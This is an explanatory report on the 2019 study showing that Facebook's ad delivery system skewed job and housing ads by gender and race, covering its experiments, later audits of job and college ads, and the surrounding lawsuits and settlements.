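# "Discrimination through Optimization": the 2019 study of how Facebook delivers job and housing ads

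## How does Facebook decide who sees an ad, and why was this disputed in 2019?

Ali, Korolova and four colleagues showed in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) that Facebook's advertising system can deliver a job ad mostly to men or mostly to women even when the advertiser targets both equally. They bought ads with the same target audience and budget and recorded who saw them. In the most extreme cases, their ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while their ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. The audiences for their housing ads also differed by race.

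Muhammad Ali and Piotr Sapiezynski, both of Northeastern University in Boston, share first authorship. Their co-authors are Miranda Bogen and Aaron Rieke of the non-profit Upturn, Aleksandra Korolova of the University of Southern California, and Alan Mislove of Northeastern. The project grew out of early experiments by Hannah Masuga, a graduate fellow at Upturn, and the ads cost a little over $8,500. The team posted a preprint on 3 April 2019 and revised it several times. One revision recomputed the confidence intervals after Martin Goodson pointed out an error, but the conclusions still held. The final version followed in September, for that year's conference on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work (CSCW).

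Two decisions determine who sees an ad on Facebook. *Ad targeting* is the advertiser's choice of which users are eligible to see it. *Ad delivery* is Facebook's choice of which eligible users actually see it. An advertiser who spends $20 a day and targets every adult in the United States will reach only a small fraction of them, and Facebook chooses which ones. Until 2019, most of the public argument about discrimination in online ads concerned targeting.

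### How the auction works

The advertiser first uploads the *ad creative*, which is the headline, text and image. It then describes the people it wants to reach, for example by age, place or interests, or by uploading personal details such as phone numbers, which Facebook matches to accounts to form a *custom audience*. It also picks an objective, which may be clicks, sales or as many *impressions* as possible (an impression is one showing of an ad to one user). Finally, it sets a budget, and Facebook usually bids on its behalf.

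Each time a space for an ad opens up on someone's screen, Facebook holds an auction for that space. Instagram, which belongs to the same company, describes the procedure in its help pages. The system gathers the ads whose target audience includes this user, computes a score for each, and shows the user the ad with the highest score. The score is the *total value*, and Nagaraj Rao and Korolova (2023), in *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook*, write it like this:

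total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, such as a click. The *estimated action rate* is Facebook's prediction of how likely this user is to produce that result. The product of the two is roughly what a single impression is worth to the advertiser. Ad quality reflects feedback from users who view or hide the ad, and is marked down for things like sensational wording. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova note that Facebook uses machine learning in calculating all three, including the bid, which it works out from the advertiser's budget and preferences.

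Facebook has changed how it publicly describes these terms. When Ali and colleagues wrote, the company said that estimated action rates reflected how well an ad performed in general, and it put the individual user's likely interest under "ad quality and relevance". *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), from the end of the same year, quotes newer wording in which the estimated action rate concerns "a particular person". Under either wording, the score includes a prediction about the individual user. Facebook's public descriptions explain only in outline how it makes that prediction.

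Suppose an employer bids $5 per click on a job ad and targets both men and women. Facebook predicts a 2% chance that a certain man will click and a 1% chance that a certain woman will. The best rival ad scores 0.07 for each of them. If ad quality is zero, the job ad scores 5 × 0.02 = 0.10 for the man, so it wins and he sees it. For the woman it scores 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, so she sees the rival ad, even though the employer targeted her too.

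Only one ad can win each space, so a modest difference in predictions can mean that one person sees the ad and another doesn't. Real audiences are less lopsided than this because predictions and rival ads vary from person to person. The advertiser can also close the gap by bidding more. At $8 per click, the job ad would score 0.08 for the woman and win both auctions.

Platforms try not to show a user several ads from the same advertiser in quick succession, and they may spread an advertiser's budget over the day, so the top bidder does not always compete. The predictions also change while an ad runs, as people click on it, hide it or scroll past. An ad's audience could therefore become skewed because of how the first viewers behaved, or it could be skewed from the start because of Facebook's initial predictions.

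### How the dispute moved from targeting to delivery

In October 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported that it had bought an ad aimed at Facebook users who were house hunting, and had excluded anyone with an "ethnic affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved the ad within 15 minutes. The ad ran in Facebook's housing categories, though ProPublica later clarified that it did not offer housing. The civil rights lawyer John Relman called the exclusion option "massively illegal". The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing ads that indicate a preference based on race, sex or several other characteristics.

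Facebook argued that ethnic affinity is not race. The company did not ask users their race; it assigned an affinity based on the pages and posts they had liked or engaged with. But a category built from behaviour can stand in for race even if nobody records race, and the same problem arose later in the dispute over ad delivery.

ProPublica (2017) reported that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, had begun examining Facebook's practices after the 2016 article. Facebook had promised changes by then, but reporters found they could still exclude users by race, gender and other characteristics. Fair housing groups, a labour union, job seekers and others brought five lawsuits and legal complaints against the company between November 2016 and September 2018.

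Facebook settled all five in March 2019; the ACLU's *Facebook Agrees to Sweeping Reforms to Curb Discriminatory Ad Targeting Practices* (2019) announced the deal on the 19th. (The ACLU, or American Civil Liberties Union, represented some of the complainants.) Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg (2019), in *Doing More to Protect Against Discrimination in Housing, Employment and Credit Advertising*, said that advertisers in those three areas could no longer target by age, gender or zip code. The parties' joint statement, the ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), has the details:

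- Housing, job and credit ads would go through a separate portal, without targeting options that describe or appear to relate to protected characteristics.
- An advertiser that targeted by location had to cover a radius of at least 15 miles.
- Facebook's "Lookalike Audience" tool, which finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, would stop considering gender, age, zip code and similar categories for these ads.

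According to the National Fair Housing Alliance (2019), one of the groups that had sued, Facebook had until 30 September to open the portal and until the end of the year to change its other tools for creating ads.

These changes restricted what advertisers could ask for. On how Facebook then chose who saw the ads, the company promised only to bring in researchers and advocates to study "the potential for unintended biases" in the algorithms of social media platforms. Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who had worked on the settled cases, said in RISMedia, a property-industry outlet, that the delivery algorithm was the most significant thing the settlements had left unreformed.

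Nine days later, on 28 March 2019, HUD (2019) announced that it was charging Facebook with violating the Fair Housing Act, after investigating a complaint that the department itself had filed in August 2018. The charge was brought before HUD's own administrative law judges, which the Act permits once an investigation has found reasonable cause to believe that discrimination occurred, though press reports called it a lawsuit. The federal government's dispute with the company continued until they settled in 2022.

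Much of HUD's *Charge of Discrimination* is about Facebook's targeting tools, including a button for excluding men or women and a map on which an advertiser could exclude an area by drawing a red line around it. But HUD also divided Facebook's process into two phases and made separate allegations about the second. The advertiser first uses Facebook's tools to define an "eligible audience", and Facebook then selects the "actual audience" from it.

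One of HUD's allegations was that Facebook considers sex, and close proxies for the other protected characteristics, when it decides who will see an ad. HUD listed possible proxies, including the pages a user visits, the apps a user has, where the user goes during the day and what the user buys. It alleged that Facebook also considers sex and these proxies when it sets prices. Facebook charges advertisers different amounts to show the same ad to different people, depending largely on how likely it thinks each person is to respond. According to HUD, it then uses those price differences to determine who sees which ad. HUD quoted an archived Facebook help page, which told advertisers that where there were "more and cheaper opportunities among men than women", the system would automatically spend more of the budget on men.

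HUD also alleged that advertisers could not prevent this even if they wanted to. If an advertiser targeted a broad audience, the system would not show the ad to a diverse one when it rated people with particular characteristics as most likely to engage. If the advertiser then targeted the missing group directly, the system still would not deliver the ad to those people, and might not deliver it at all. According to HUD, this could happen without anyone at Facebook intending it. The pages that people "like" vary sharply by protected class, so software that groups users by their likes and treats each group as having a shared interest in housing ads will operate "just like an advertiser who intentionally targets or excludes users" by protected class.

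HUD's argument about how such a system could behave is plausible and fits the auction formula, but the charge contains little evidence of how Facebook's system did behave. Its citations are to Facebook's own documentation. HUD asserted that housing ads reached audiences of tens of thousands that were nearly all men or nearly all women, but it identified no particular ad and did not say how much of the imbalance came from the advertisers' own targeting.

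Facebook responded in a statement to ProPublica that "HUD had no evidence and finding that our AI systems discriminate against people." A spokesperson also said the company had declined, for privacy reasons, to give HUD data about who was actually seeing ads. Facebook was therefore faulting HUD for having no evidence while holding records that could have settled the question. Axios' *HUD files charges against Facebook over ad discrimination* (2019) gave the company's fuller account, that talks broke down because HUD "insisted on access to sensitive information" without adequate safeguards. HUD would not discuss the negotiations, so the press had only Facebook's side of them.

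The preprint appeared six days after the charge, so the study did not prompt HUD to act. The researchers added measurements of who saw the ads. They had no access to Facebook's internal data either, so they bought ads themselves and used the breakdown of an ad's audience by age, gender and location that Facebook shows any paying advertiser.

### What researchers already knew

Anja Lambrecht of London Business School and Catherine Tucker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had tried this earlier, and first posted a working paper on it in October 2016. The journal version, *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019), came out online a week after Ali and colleagues' preprint. Lambrecht and Tucker had run a plain Facebook ad in 191 countries for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, targeting both men and women over 18. Over 20% more men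 than women saw it. The gap was widest in mid-career, with about 412,000 impressions among men aged 35 to 44 and 284,000 among women of the same age.

Women who saw the ad clicked on it 0.167% of the time, compared with 0.131% for men, so a lack of interest among women does not appear to explain the gap. The gap also did not track women's education, women's employment or general gender inequality in each country. Lambrecht and Tucker attributed it to price. Their separate data on advertising costs indicated that women are on average more expensive to reach, apparently because shops and consumer brands compete for them as the people who control much household spending. An algorithm that tries to get the most from a fixed budget will then show the ad to more men. In the invented example, the job ad could score 0.10 for both the man and the woman, but she would not see it if a cosmetics company's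 ad scored 0.12 for her.

This is a good explanation that requires no prejudice in the software, but it left much unresolved. The price difference for the careers ad was a small fraction of a cent, according to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, though Tucker said such differences add up. Lambrecht and Tucker could also observe clicks only from people selected by the auction, which they called a "black box". If women cost more to reach, the women who saw the ad would tend to be those Facebook already rated as especially likely to click. Their high click rate is therefore weak evidence of what Facebook predicted for the women who never saw it.

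By early 2019, researchers had documented a skew in who saw ads and identified a likely economic cause, but nobody had separated the effect of the price of reaching people from the effect of Facebook's predictions about them. Running a single ad could not separate the two effects, because both influence the same auction. Researchers would need to run several different ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that each faced the same competition from other advertisers.

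## Why can an ad aimed at everyone reach mostly men or mostly women?

Ali and colleagues ran matched groups of ads that differed in only one feature, such as the image.

The researchers started all the ads in a group at the same time, because the people on Facebook and the bids of other advertisers change over the day. If a cosmetics ad ran at noon and a bodybuilding ad at midnight, their audiences might differ only because different people were online. If the two ads run at the same time and women are expensive to reach, they are expensive for both ads, and both audiences may be mostly male. If one ad instead reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, the system must be treating the two ads differently, because rival bids alone can't produce that split.

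This is also why the researchers counted as skew only differences between ads that had run at the same time. A single ad's audience could be 60% male simply because more men were online.

It is harder to separate these causes using records of what ordinary users see. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) examined ads whose advertisers had kept the default target of all US adults, and found that Facebook still skewed the delivery of scam ads towards Hispanic participants. The advertisers' targeting can't explain that skew, but they chose their own budgets and dates, so price could still explain part of it.

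### The audiences and the measurements

The researchers often ran several copies of an ad and did not want the copies to bid against each other, so they generated 20 lists of a million random, valid North American phone numbers and uploaded each as a custom audience. Facebook matched about 220,000 users on each list. Because no number appeared on two lists, each copy could have its own audience. Many of the early ads reached people outside North America, perhaps travellers or people who had registered with false numbers, so the researchers restricted the audiences to adults located in the United States.

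The researchers also repeated some experiments with all adult US users as the target and found equivalent skews, so the phone lists were not the cause. Competition among their own ads does not seem to be the cause either. Most of the same team reran some ads separately in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, a later study of political ads, and the skews were similar.

For most of the 2019 ads, the team set a budget of $20 a day, ran the ad for about six hours, and told Facebook to find people likely to click the link. Every two minutes the team collected Facebook's figures on *reach*, the number of users who had seen the ad at least once. The share of men is the number of men reached divided by the total number of men and women reached. This leaves out users with no listed gender, who made up at most 1% of any audience.

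Two audiences will always differ a little by chance. To check whether a difference was too large for that, Ali and colleagues used a standard test for comparing two proportions:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the share of men in both audiences combined. The denominator is the typical size of a difference due to chance. The researchers called a result significant if Z was at least 2.576. Chance alone would produce a Z at least that far from zero, in either direction, in about 1% of comparisons.

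Suppose two ads reach 1,000 people each, and men make up 60% of one audience and 50% of the other. The combined share of men is 55%, so the bottom of the fraction is √(0.55 × 0.45 × 0.002), or about 0.022. Dividing the gap of 0.10 by this gives a Z of about 4.5, well over the threshold. If the ads had reached only 100 people each, the same gap would give a Z of about 1.4 and could reasonably be explained by chance.

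The formula treats each viewer as an independent draw, which isn't quite accurate because the system adjusts delivery as an ad runs. A few early clicks could change who sees the ad later, so the audiences of two identical ads might differ by more than the formula predicts. Small differences between single ads therefore call for some caution, even when they are statistically significant. This effect is a much less plausible explanation for the largest differences in the study, or for those that recurred across several copies of an ad and several audiences.

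### A bigger budget reached more women

Lambrecht and Tucker had suggested that their science careers ad reached more men because women cost more to reach. If so, an ad with a larger budget should reach a larger share of women. Ali and colleagues tested this by running one ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, several times at each budget.

The share of men in the audience fell from over 55% at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ad targeted all US users and −0.73 when it targeted the custom audiences (−1 would be a perfectly straight downward line). The researchers suggest that the correlation was stronger for all US users because a larger audience gives the delivery system more freedom to choose.

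Facebook bids for the advertiser and tries to get as many clicks as it can for the money. It can spend a small budget entirely on the cheapest opportunities, but with a larger one it uses those up and has to bid for people who cost more. For example, if 300 men and 100 women are available at one cent each, and another 200 men and 400 women at two cents, an advertiser with $4 or less buys only from the one-cent group, which is 75% male. An advertiser with $16 can afford everyone, and reaches 500 men and 500 women.

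The costs in *Ad Delivery Algorithms* fit this account. When the team ran an ad for the presidential candidate Bernie Sanders to an audience of liberals, the first 1,000 people cost about $5 to reach. After the ad had reached 10,000, the next 1,000 cost about $15. Small budgets are also common. The same study cites an analysis of Facebook's political ad archive in which advertisers had spent less than $100 on 82% of the ads.

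Ali and colleagues attribute the budget effect to demand from other advertisers. That is probably at least part of the explanation, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because it changed only the budget of a single ad. An advertiser also has to bid more to reach someone Facebook considers unlikely to click. Women may have been more expensive to reach because other advertisers wanted them, because Facebook expected fewer of them to click on this ad, or both. Changing the ad while holding the budget fixed can distinguish these explanations, and it had a far larger effect than changing the budget.

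### The image mattered most

The researchers made two deliberately stereotypical ads, one about bodybuilding and one about cosmetics, and gave them the same budget and the same target audience of men and women. The first versions had no headline, no text and a blank white picture. They differed only in their links, which went to bodybuilding.com and elle.com. Even so, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% men and the cosmetics ad's was 40%.

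Adding the text or the headline to the link made no significant difference to either ad's audience. Adding the image changed both audiences dramatically, to over 75% men for the bodybuilding ad and over 90% women for the cosmetics ad. Adding the text and headline to an ad that already had its image made no further significant difference.

The paper gives three different figures for the share of men in the bodybuilding ad's audience: over 75% in the description of the results, over 80% in the introduction, and 91% in the chart caption. Ali's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Harms of Personalization through Advertising* (2023), reprints the study with the same discrepancy. This report uses 75%, the most cautious figure, but the contrast with the cosmetics ad is huge whichever is right.

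The team then swapped the two ads' pictures but kept each ad's words and link. The ad with the bodybuilding picture and cosmetics text came closest to an even split between men and women, while the ad with the cosmetics picture and bodybuilding text still went mainly to women. Both mismatched ads had less skewed audiences than the originals, so the words and link must have some influence when they conflict with the picture. It is unknown how Facebook combined the picture, words and link.

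This evidence doesn't establish whether the skew came from Facebook's initial predictions or from how the first viewers behaved. The audiences were skewed from the earliest readings, which suggests the predictions were responsible, but a system that learned quickly from its first viewers might produce much the same pattern.

In another test, the researchers ran the two original ads for 6 hours and 32 minutes, then swapped their images. Within an hour, the gender proportions had reversed. If the audience depended mainly on how earlier viewers had responded, six hours of responses should have slowed the change. Men's and women's click rates also did not change significantly after the swap, so clicks do not seem to explain the reversal.

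This is suggestive, but clicks are uncommon and few men saw the cosmetics ad, so a moderate change in their behaviour could easily have gone undetected. Facebook might also record behaviour that advertisers can't see. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* mentions the time a user spends looking at an ad, which could affect delivery without appearing in any report to the advertiser. To rule out viewers' reactions as the cause, the researchers needed ads that looked the same to people but different to software.

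### Pictures that nobody could see

Some image formats store a transparency value for each pixel alongside its colour. If every pixel is 98% transparent, a person sees almost nothing, but a program that ignores the transparency would still read the whole picture.

Ali and colleagues chose five images that they thought would stereotypically interest men and five that would interest women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. They couldn't use fully transparent copies because Facebook treated them as duplicates and refused the upload. Facebook also increased the contrast, making the pictures visible again, when the researchers chose traffic as the ad's objective, as they did in most of their experiments. With the objective set to reach, meaning as many different people as possible, the pictures appeared as white squares. The researchers confirmed this by targeting themselves with the ads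 and viewing them in the mobile app and a desktop browser.

They then ran 25 ads at once: the ten visible images, the ten transparent copies and five truly blank white images. All 25 had the same headline, text and link.

In the custom audiences, men made up about 43% of the people reached by ads with masculine images and 39% of those reached by ads with feminine images. The blank ads fell in between. When the team repeated the experiment on all US users, the shares were roughly 60% and 45%, and the difference between the masculine and feminine images was statistically significant even for the transparent images alone (Z > 10). The researchers did not detect a difference between the transparent copies and the visible originals in either experiment.

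The transparent ads all looked like white squares to people, so men and women had no reason to respond differently to the ones that hid a masculine picture. Any difference in who saw them had to come from something that could read the file, most likely Facebook software that classifies images automatically and uses the results in its predictions about users. This is the study's strongest evidence that Facebook's predictions can skew an ad's audience even when men and women don't react to the ad differently.

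Automatic classification may not account for all of the bodybuilding and cosmetics result. The gaps here were much smaller, though the pictures and the objective were also different. When ads are visible and ask for clicks, viewers' reactions may add to the initial skew. But making these ten pictures visible had no measurable effect on who saw them, which is hard to explain if reactions contributed much to the skew.

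*Ad Delivery Algorithms* describes a similar trick with links instead of images. When Facebook reviews an ad, it automatically visits the linked page. The researchers ran three identical ads urging people to register to vote, and set up their web server to recognise visits from Facebook's computers. It sent those computers a copy of Donald Trump's campaign site for one ad, a copy of Bernie Sanders's for another, and a neutral page about voting for the third. Anyone else who clicked went to the neutral page. Facebook still delivered the ads according to the partisan content that only its computers had received. In one audience of conservatives, reaching the same number of people cost 1.5 times as much with the hidden Sanders page as with the hidden Trump page.

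That experiment concerned political leaning, not gender, but it supports the same explanation with a different part of the ad. It also suggests that Facebook could have used the content of linked pages, which might explain why a blank ad linking to bodybuilding.com would reach more men than one linking to elle.com.

### Where the associations might come from

The researchers did not find out how the image classifier works. It may read the original file and ignore the transparency. Or it may use the version that users see, in which the almost-white pixels could still vary enough for software to detect. The experiments also do not show which features of an image the classifier responds to, since photographs of bodybuilders and cosmetics differ in many ways.

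In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (2022), Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues tested how the person pictured in an ad affects who sees it. They ran the same ad for a career guide with 100 stock photographs, changing only the person pictured. The people varied in age, gender and race. Ads showing children reached an audience that was 59% women, compared with 48% to 52% for ads showing other age groups. The race of the person pictured also affected who saw the ad.

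Stock photographs also vary in clothing, lighting and expression, so the team repeated the test with computer-generated faces. They could make the same imaginary person look older or younger, male or female, while keeping most else in the picture constant, though turning a male face into a female one tended to add a smile. Most of the patterns persisted, so Facebook's system seems to respond to the apparent demographics of a face.

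In the stock photograph experiment, pictures of women did not reach a more female audience overall, and pictures of teenage girls went mostly to men. Men over 55 saw a disproportionate number of the ads showing younger women. This looks more like a pattern Facebook's delivery system learned from what people had looked at or clicked on before than a rule somebody wrote, though the experiment can't establish this.

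Meta's description of its ad system makes such learning plausible. According to Instagram's help page, the models that estimate action rates may use a person's activity on and off the company's services, and their predictions improve as more people view ads, give feedback or click. If men had clicked more often than women on earlier ads with pictures of gyms, the system could predict that men would also be more likely to click on a new gym ad, even before anyone had seen it.

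The skew in delivery of the ads with transparent images can't have come from the reactions of the people who saw them, but it could have come from earlier users' reactions to earlier ads. The associations might also have come from elsewhere, such as the data used to train the image classifier. The source matters for judging the predictions, because a system trained on clicks could be picking up real average differences in what men and women click on, exaggerating those differences, or repeating the effects of how it delivered earlier ads. Ali and colleagues could observe only the output, and separating these possibilities would require Facebook's training data and its records of earlier ads.

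## Did job and housing ads reach skewed audiences, and was that discrimination?

Ali and colleagues used ads for bodybuilding and cosmetics to isolate what Facebook's system was responding to, but missing such an ad doesn't affect anyone's chances of getting a job. They therefore also ran realistic ads for jobs and housing, and measured who saw them by race as well as gender. Facebook reports the gender of the people an ad reaches but not their race, so the researchers had to infer it.

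### Using location to measure race

North Carolina publishes voter records that include each voter's name, address and self-reported race. Facebook tells advertisers how many people an ad reached in each media market, a group of counties that receive similar television and radio stations. The researchers used both to estimate the racial makeup of an ad's audience. They uploaded a custom audience of about 900,000 white voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham markets and about 890,000 Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and two other markets. If an ad reached 600 people in Raleigh–Durham and 400 in Charlotte, they counted its audience as 60% white.

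Some people will have moved since they registered, and a white voter who had left Raleigh for Charlotte would count as Black. Such errors should affect all the ads about equally, and by mixing the two groups they would tend to hide differences between ads. About 10% of the ads' audience was outside all of the chosen markets, so the researchers left those people out. The first version of the preprint wrongly put this share at 40–50%. At Facebook's request, the researchers changed a chart label from "Fraction of white users" to "Estimated fraction of white users", which is fair, since they never observed race directly.

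Facebook did not disclose how many voters of each race it had matched to accounts, so an even split isn't the right benchmark for race. As with gender, only a difference in audience between ads that ran together counts as skew.

The researchers ran three ads that linked to lists of the previous year's best albums. The ad for the general list reached an audience that was 45% white, compared with 80% for the country list and 13% for the hip-hop list. They acknowledge that this could be the system working as intended, if musical tastes differ by race on average. They then applied the same method to job and housing ads, where skewed audiences matter more.

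### Ads for jobs

The team advertised jobs in 11 occupations: doctors, lawyers, AI developers, nurses, preschool teachers, secretaries, restaurant cashiers, supermarket cashiers, taxi drivers, janitors and lumberjacks. Each ad linked to the matching category on a real job site. The ad for each occupation had five versions, with stock photographs showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or no people. All 55 ads ran for 24 hours with the same budget and target audience.

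The most skewed audiences included those for ads for lumber jobs (90% male and 72% white) and supermarket jobs (85% female). The audience for taxi job ads was 75% Black, and the audience for janitor job ads was over 65% women and over 75% Black. Because the ads ran at the same time, competition from other advertisers alone can't explain these differences.

The 11 occupations form 55 pairs, and with that many comparisons some pairs could appear to differ by chance. The researchers therefore divided their usual 1% significance threshold by 55, and most of the differences remained significant. But the wording, pictures and links all varied between occupations, so it's unclear from this experiment which of them caused the skew.

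Unlike the gender skew, the racial skew could be partly due to region, because all the white people in the target audience came from one part of North Carolina and all the Black people from another. If taxi work appealed more to people in Charlotte than in Raleigh, whatever their race, the taxi ads would have appeared to favour Black users. The music ads used the same audience and have the same problem. But region would have to matter a great deal to explain why the audience for the lumber ads was 72% white and the audience for the janitor ads was less than 25% white.

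### Ads for housing

For the housing ads, the team dealt with this problem by running every ad on two audiences. One had white voters from the first group of markets and Black voters from the second, and the other had the reverse. Combining the results should largely cancel out any regional preference.

The housing ads offered cheap or luxury homes, to rent or buy, and linked to real listings in North Carolina. They ran for 12 hours alongside a generic ad that linked to Google. The audience was about 51% Black for cheap houses for sale and about 73% Black for luxury rentals. There was little skew by gender.

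The generic ad, which had nothing to do with housing, reached an audience that was about 72% Black, close to the 73% for the luxury rental ads. The ads for cheap houses reached an unusually white audience by comparison. This suggests that Facebook was showing Black users fewer of the ads for cheap houses to buy, rather than steering them towards luxury rentals.

### When is skew discrimination?

Ali and colleagues write that skew in job and housing ads is "potentially discriminatory in a legal sense". They do not claim that skew is always wrong. Showing cosmetics ads to a skewed audience, for example, may reinforce a stereotype but is unlikely to break the law.

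US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that has unequal effects without adequate justification, whatever the intention. The 2019 experiments bear mainly on disparate impact, because they measured outcomes. They couldn't show whether Facebook's software used gender or race as an input or relied on other information that correlated with them.

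The researchers also caution that their results describe only their own ads. All of their lumber ads went mostly to white men, but another employer's might not. They still think the size of the skew strongly suggests that real employers' ads are affected too. That seems reasonable for ads like theirs, but 55 ads with stock photographs can't establish how common such skew is or how large it typically is.

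The researchers point out that an employer who advertises in a magazine read mostly by men has chosen that magazine, and that a woman who wants to see the ads can buy a copy. On Facebook, an employer can ask for a broad audience and still not get one, and a woman has no practical way to find out which job ads she isn't seeing.

The main objection is that Facebook may be responding to real differences between people. If more men than women have forestry experience, a system that selected only for qualifications would still show lumber ads mostly to men. The 2019 study can't rule this out, because the jobs it advertised, such as taxi driver and supermarket cashier, call for different skills.

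### Comparing similar jobs

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) accounted for qualifications by advertising pairs of similar jobs at companies whose workforces differ by gender. Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination, allows employers to prefer people with characteristics that a job genuinely requires. It is unclear whether Title VII covers ad platforms, but if it does, a platform might defend skewed delivery on these grounds. That defence would be much harder to make if the two jobs required the same qualifications.

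The first pair of ads was for delivery drivers at the pizza chain Domino's and the grocery service Instacart. According to the audit, 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. The Domino's figure comes from a British pay report, though the ads ran in North Carolina. The second pair was for software engineers at the chip maker Nvidia, where women may have held as few as 14% of technical jobs, and at Netflix, where they held 35%. The third was for sales staff at a jeweller, Reeds, and a car dealership, Leith. Nationally, women held 62% of sales jobs in jewellery stores and 17.9% in car dealerships.

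If Facebook's system delivered ads based only on qualifications, both ads in a pair should have reached about the same share of women. If it had learned from who already worked in such jobs, or from who had clicked on similar ads, more women should have seen the ads for Instacart, Netflix and Reeds. The researchers used neutral pictures, such as company logos and offices, and asked the platforms to show the ads to people likely to take an action such as applying. In February 2021, they ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, using different audiences.

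All nine trials on Facebook showed a statistically significant skew in the predicted direction. Eight of the nine trials on LinkedIn showed no significant skew, and the ninth barely reached significance. The researchers conclude that differences in qualifications can't explain the skew on Facebook.

The contrast with LinkedIn is less certain. LinkedIn doesn't report gender, so the auditors inferred it from the county where each ad appeared, and LinkedIn withheld the location for 31–43% of the impressions in the trials for which the paper gives a breakdown. In one of the driver trials, women made up an estimated 54% of the remaining impressions for Instacart and 49% for Domino's. Each figure is based on fewer than 500 impressions, so the gap could easily be chance, but a real skew of that size could also go undetected. LinkedIn may well have been less skewed than Facebook, but the audit doesn't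 show that it had no skew.

Employers who ask for people likely to apply might share responsibility for the skew, since men and women may respond differently to an ad. Imana and colleagues repeated the Facebook trials with the objective set to reach instead. The gaps shrank, so an employer's choice of objective can apparently make the skew worse, but at least two of the three trials for each type of job were still significantly skewed.

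The audit controlled for qualifications much better than it controlled for interest. Men and women equally qualified for both jobs might still prefer different employers. For example, more men might want to work for Nvidia because they know its graphics cards from video games. If so, Facebook could be predicting people's responses accurately. But interest in an employer isn't a job requirement, and the makeup of a company's existing workforce may affect who is interested. A woman who would have applied to Domino's can miss the ad because other women were less likely to click on it.

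A Facebook spokesperson told The Intercept (2021) that the system "takes into account many signals" in choosing ads for people. That describes ad personalisation in general, but it doesn't explain why ads for two similar driving jobs reached different audiences.

### Ads for colleges

The same three researchers, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, later tested for racial skew in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024). They paired for-profit colleges that had many Black students with public universities that had few. All the schools offered online, part-time degrees, and most admitted the great majority of applicants, so qualifications should have mattered little. Each pair of ads ran for 24 hours on an audience of 15,000 white and 15,000 Black voters from North Carolina, and again on another audience in which the white and Black voters' regions were swapped.

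In the first round, the ads showed a campus or a logo and had almost identical wording. In the second, the researchers used pictures from the colleges' own ads, with a Black person for each for-profit college and a white person for each public one, because those faces appeared most often in the colleges' advertising. The table shows the Black share of the for-profit ad's audience minus the Black share of the public ad's audience, in percentage points. Each cell has one result for each of the two audiences.

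| For-profit and public college | Black share of students | Gap with neutral ads | Gap with realistic ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer and Colorado State | 79% and 7% | 6, 7 | 10, 11 |
| American InterContinental and Fort Hays State | 29% and 2% | 3, 2 | 12, 13 |
| Monroe and Arizona State | 42% and 7% | 4, 5 | 9, 12 |

Every for-profit ad reached a larger share of Black users than the public ad that ran beside it. With neutral ads, five of the six differences were statistically significant, and with realistic ads all six were. The gaps between the neutral ads are small compared with those between the 2019 job ads, but here the software had little information to use except the name of the college and the page the ad linked to.

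These results also help address the weakness in the 2019 job experiment. Reversing which race was paired with which region barely changed the gaps, so region seems to have had little effect. This makes region a less likely explanation for most of the earlier skew, though it doesn't prove that region had little effect on the ads for taxi drivers.

Strayer may be better known among Black users, perhaps because of its past advertising or because they know people who studied there. The researchers suspect that Meta's system learned from this kind of history. This could have serious consequences if a college has treated its students badly. The team tested three for-profit colleges, DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, that the US Department of Education listed as having faced lawsuits or fines over deceptive marketing. In one trial, DeVry's ad reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44%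 for Colorado State's. The difference was significant for two of the three pairs.

By the time of this audit, Meta had begun adjusting its delivery of housing ads under a settlement with the US government. It later extended the change to job and credit ads, but not to education ads.

### Facebook's response and its legal immunity

Facebook did not dispute the 2019 results in its public statement. A spokesperson told The Intercept that the company had made important changes to its targeting tools and that "we've been looking at our ad delivery system". The spokesperson said the company was consulting academics and civil rights experts and exploring further changes. Ali and colleagues had argued that restrictions on targeting would not solve the problem and could make delivery matter more. An employer who can no longer target narrowly has to choose a larger audience, which gives Facebook more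 people to choose from.

The study also challenged one of Facebook's main legal defences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, generally protects websites from liability for content that other people provide. In an earlier case, Facebook had argued that this protection covered its ads because advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Ali and colleagues called this claim misleading because Facebook plays a part in delivering the ads. No court had yet directly considered how Section 230 applied to ad delivery.

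A California appeal court has since ruled against Meta in a suit by a 48-year-old woman who said her age and gender had kept her from seeing life insurance ads, according to the ACLU's *California's Court of Appeals Rules that Meta Can't Evade Liability*. Her case concerned both the tools advertisers use and those Facebook runs itself. Real Women in Trucking (2022), an organisation of women truck drivers, filed a charge with the federal employment regulator alleging gender and age discrimination in Facebook job ads.

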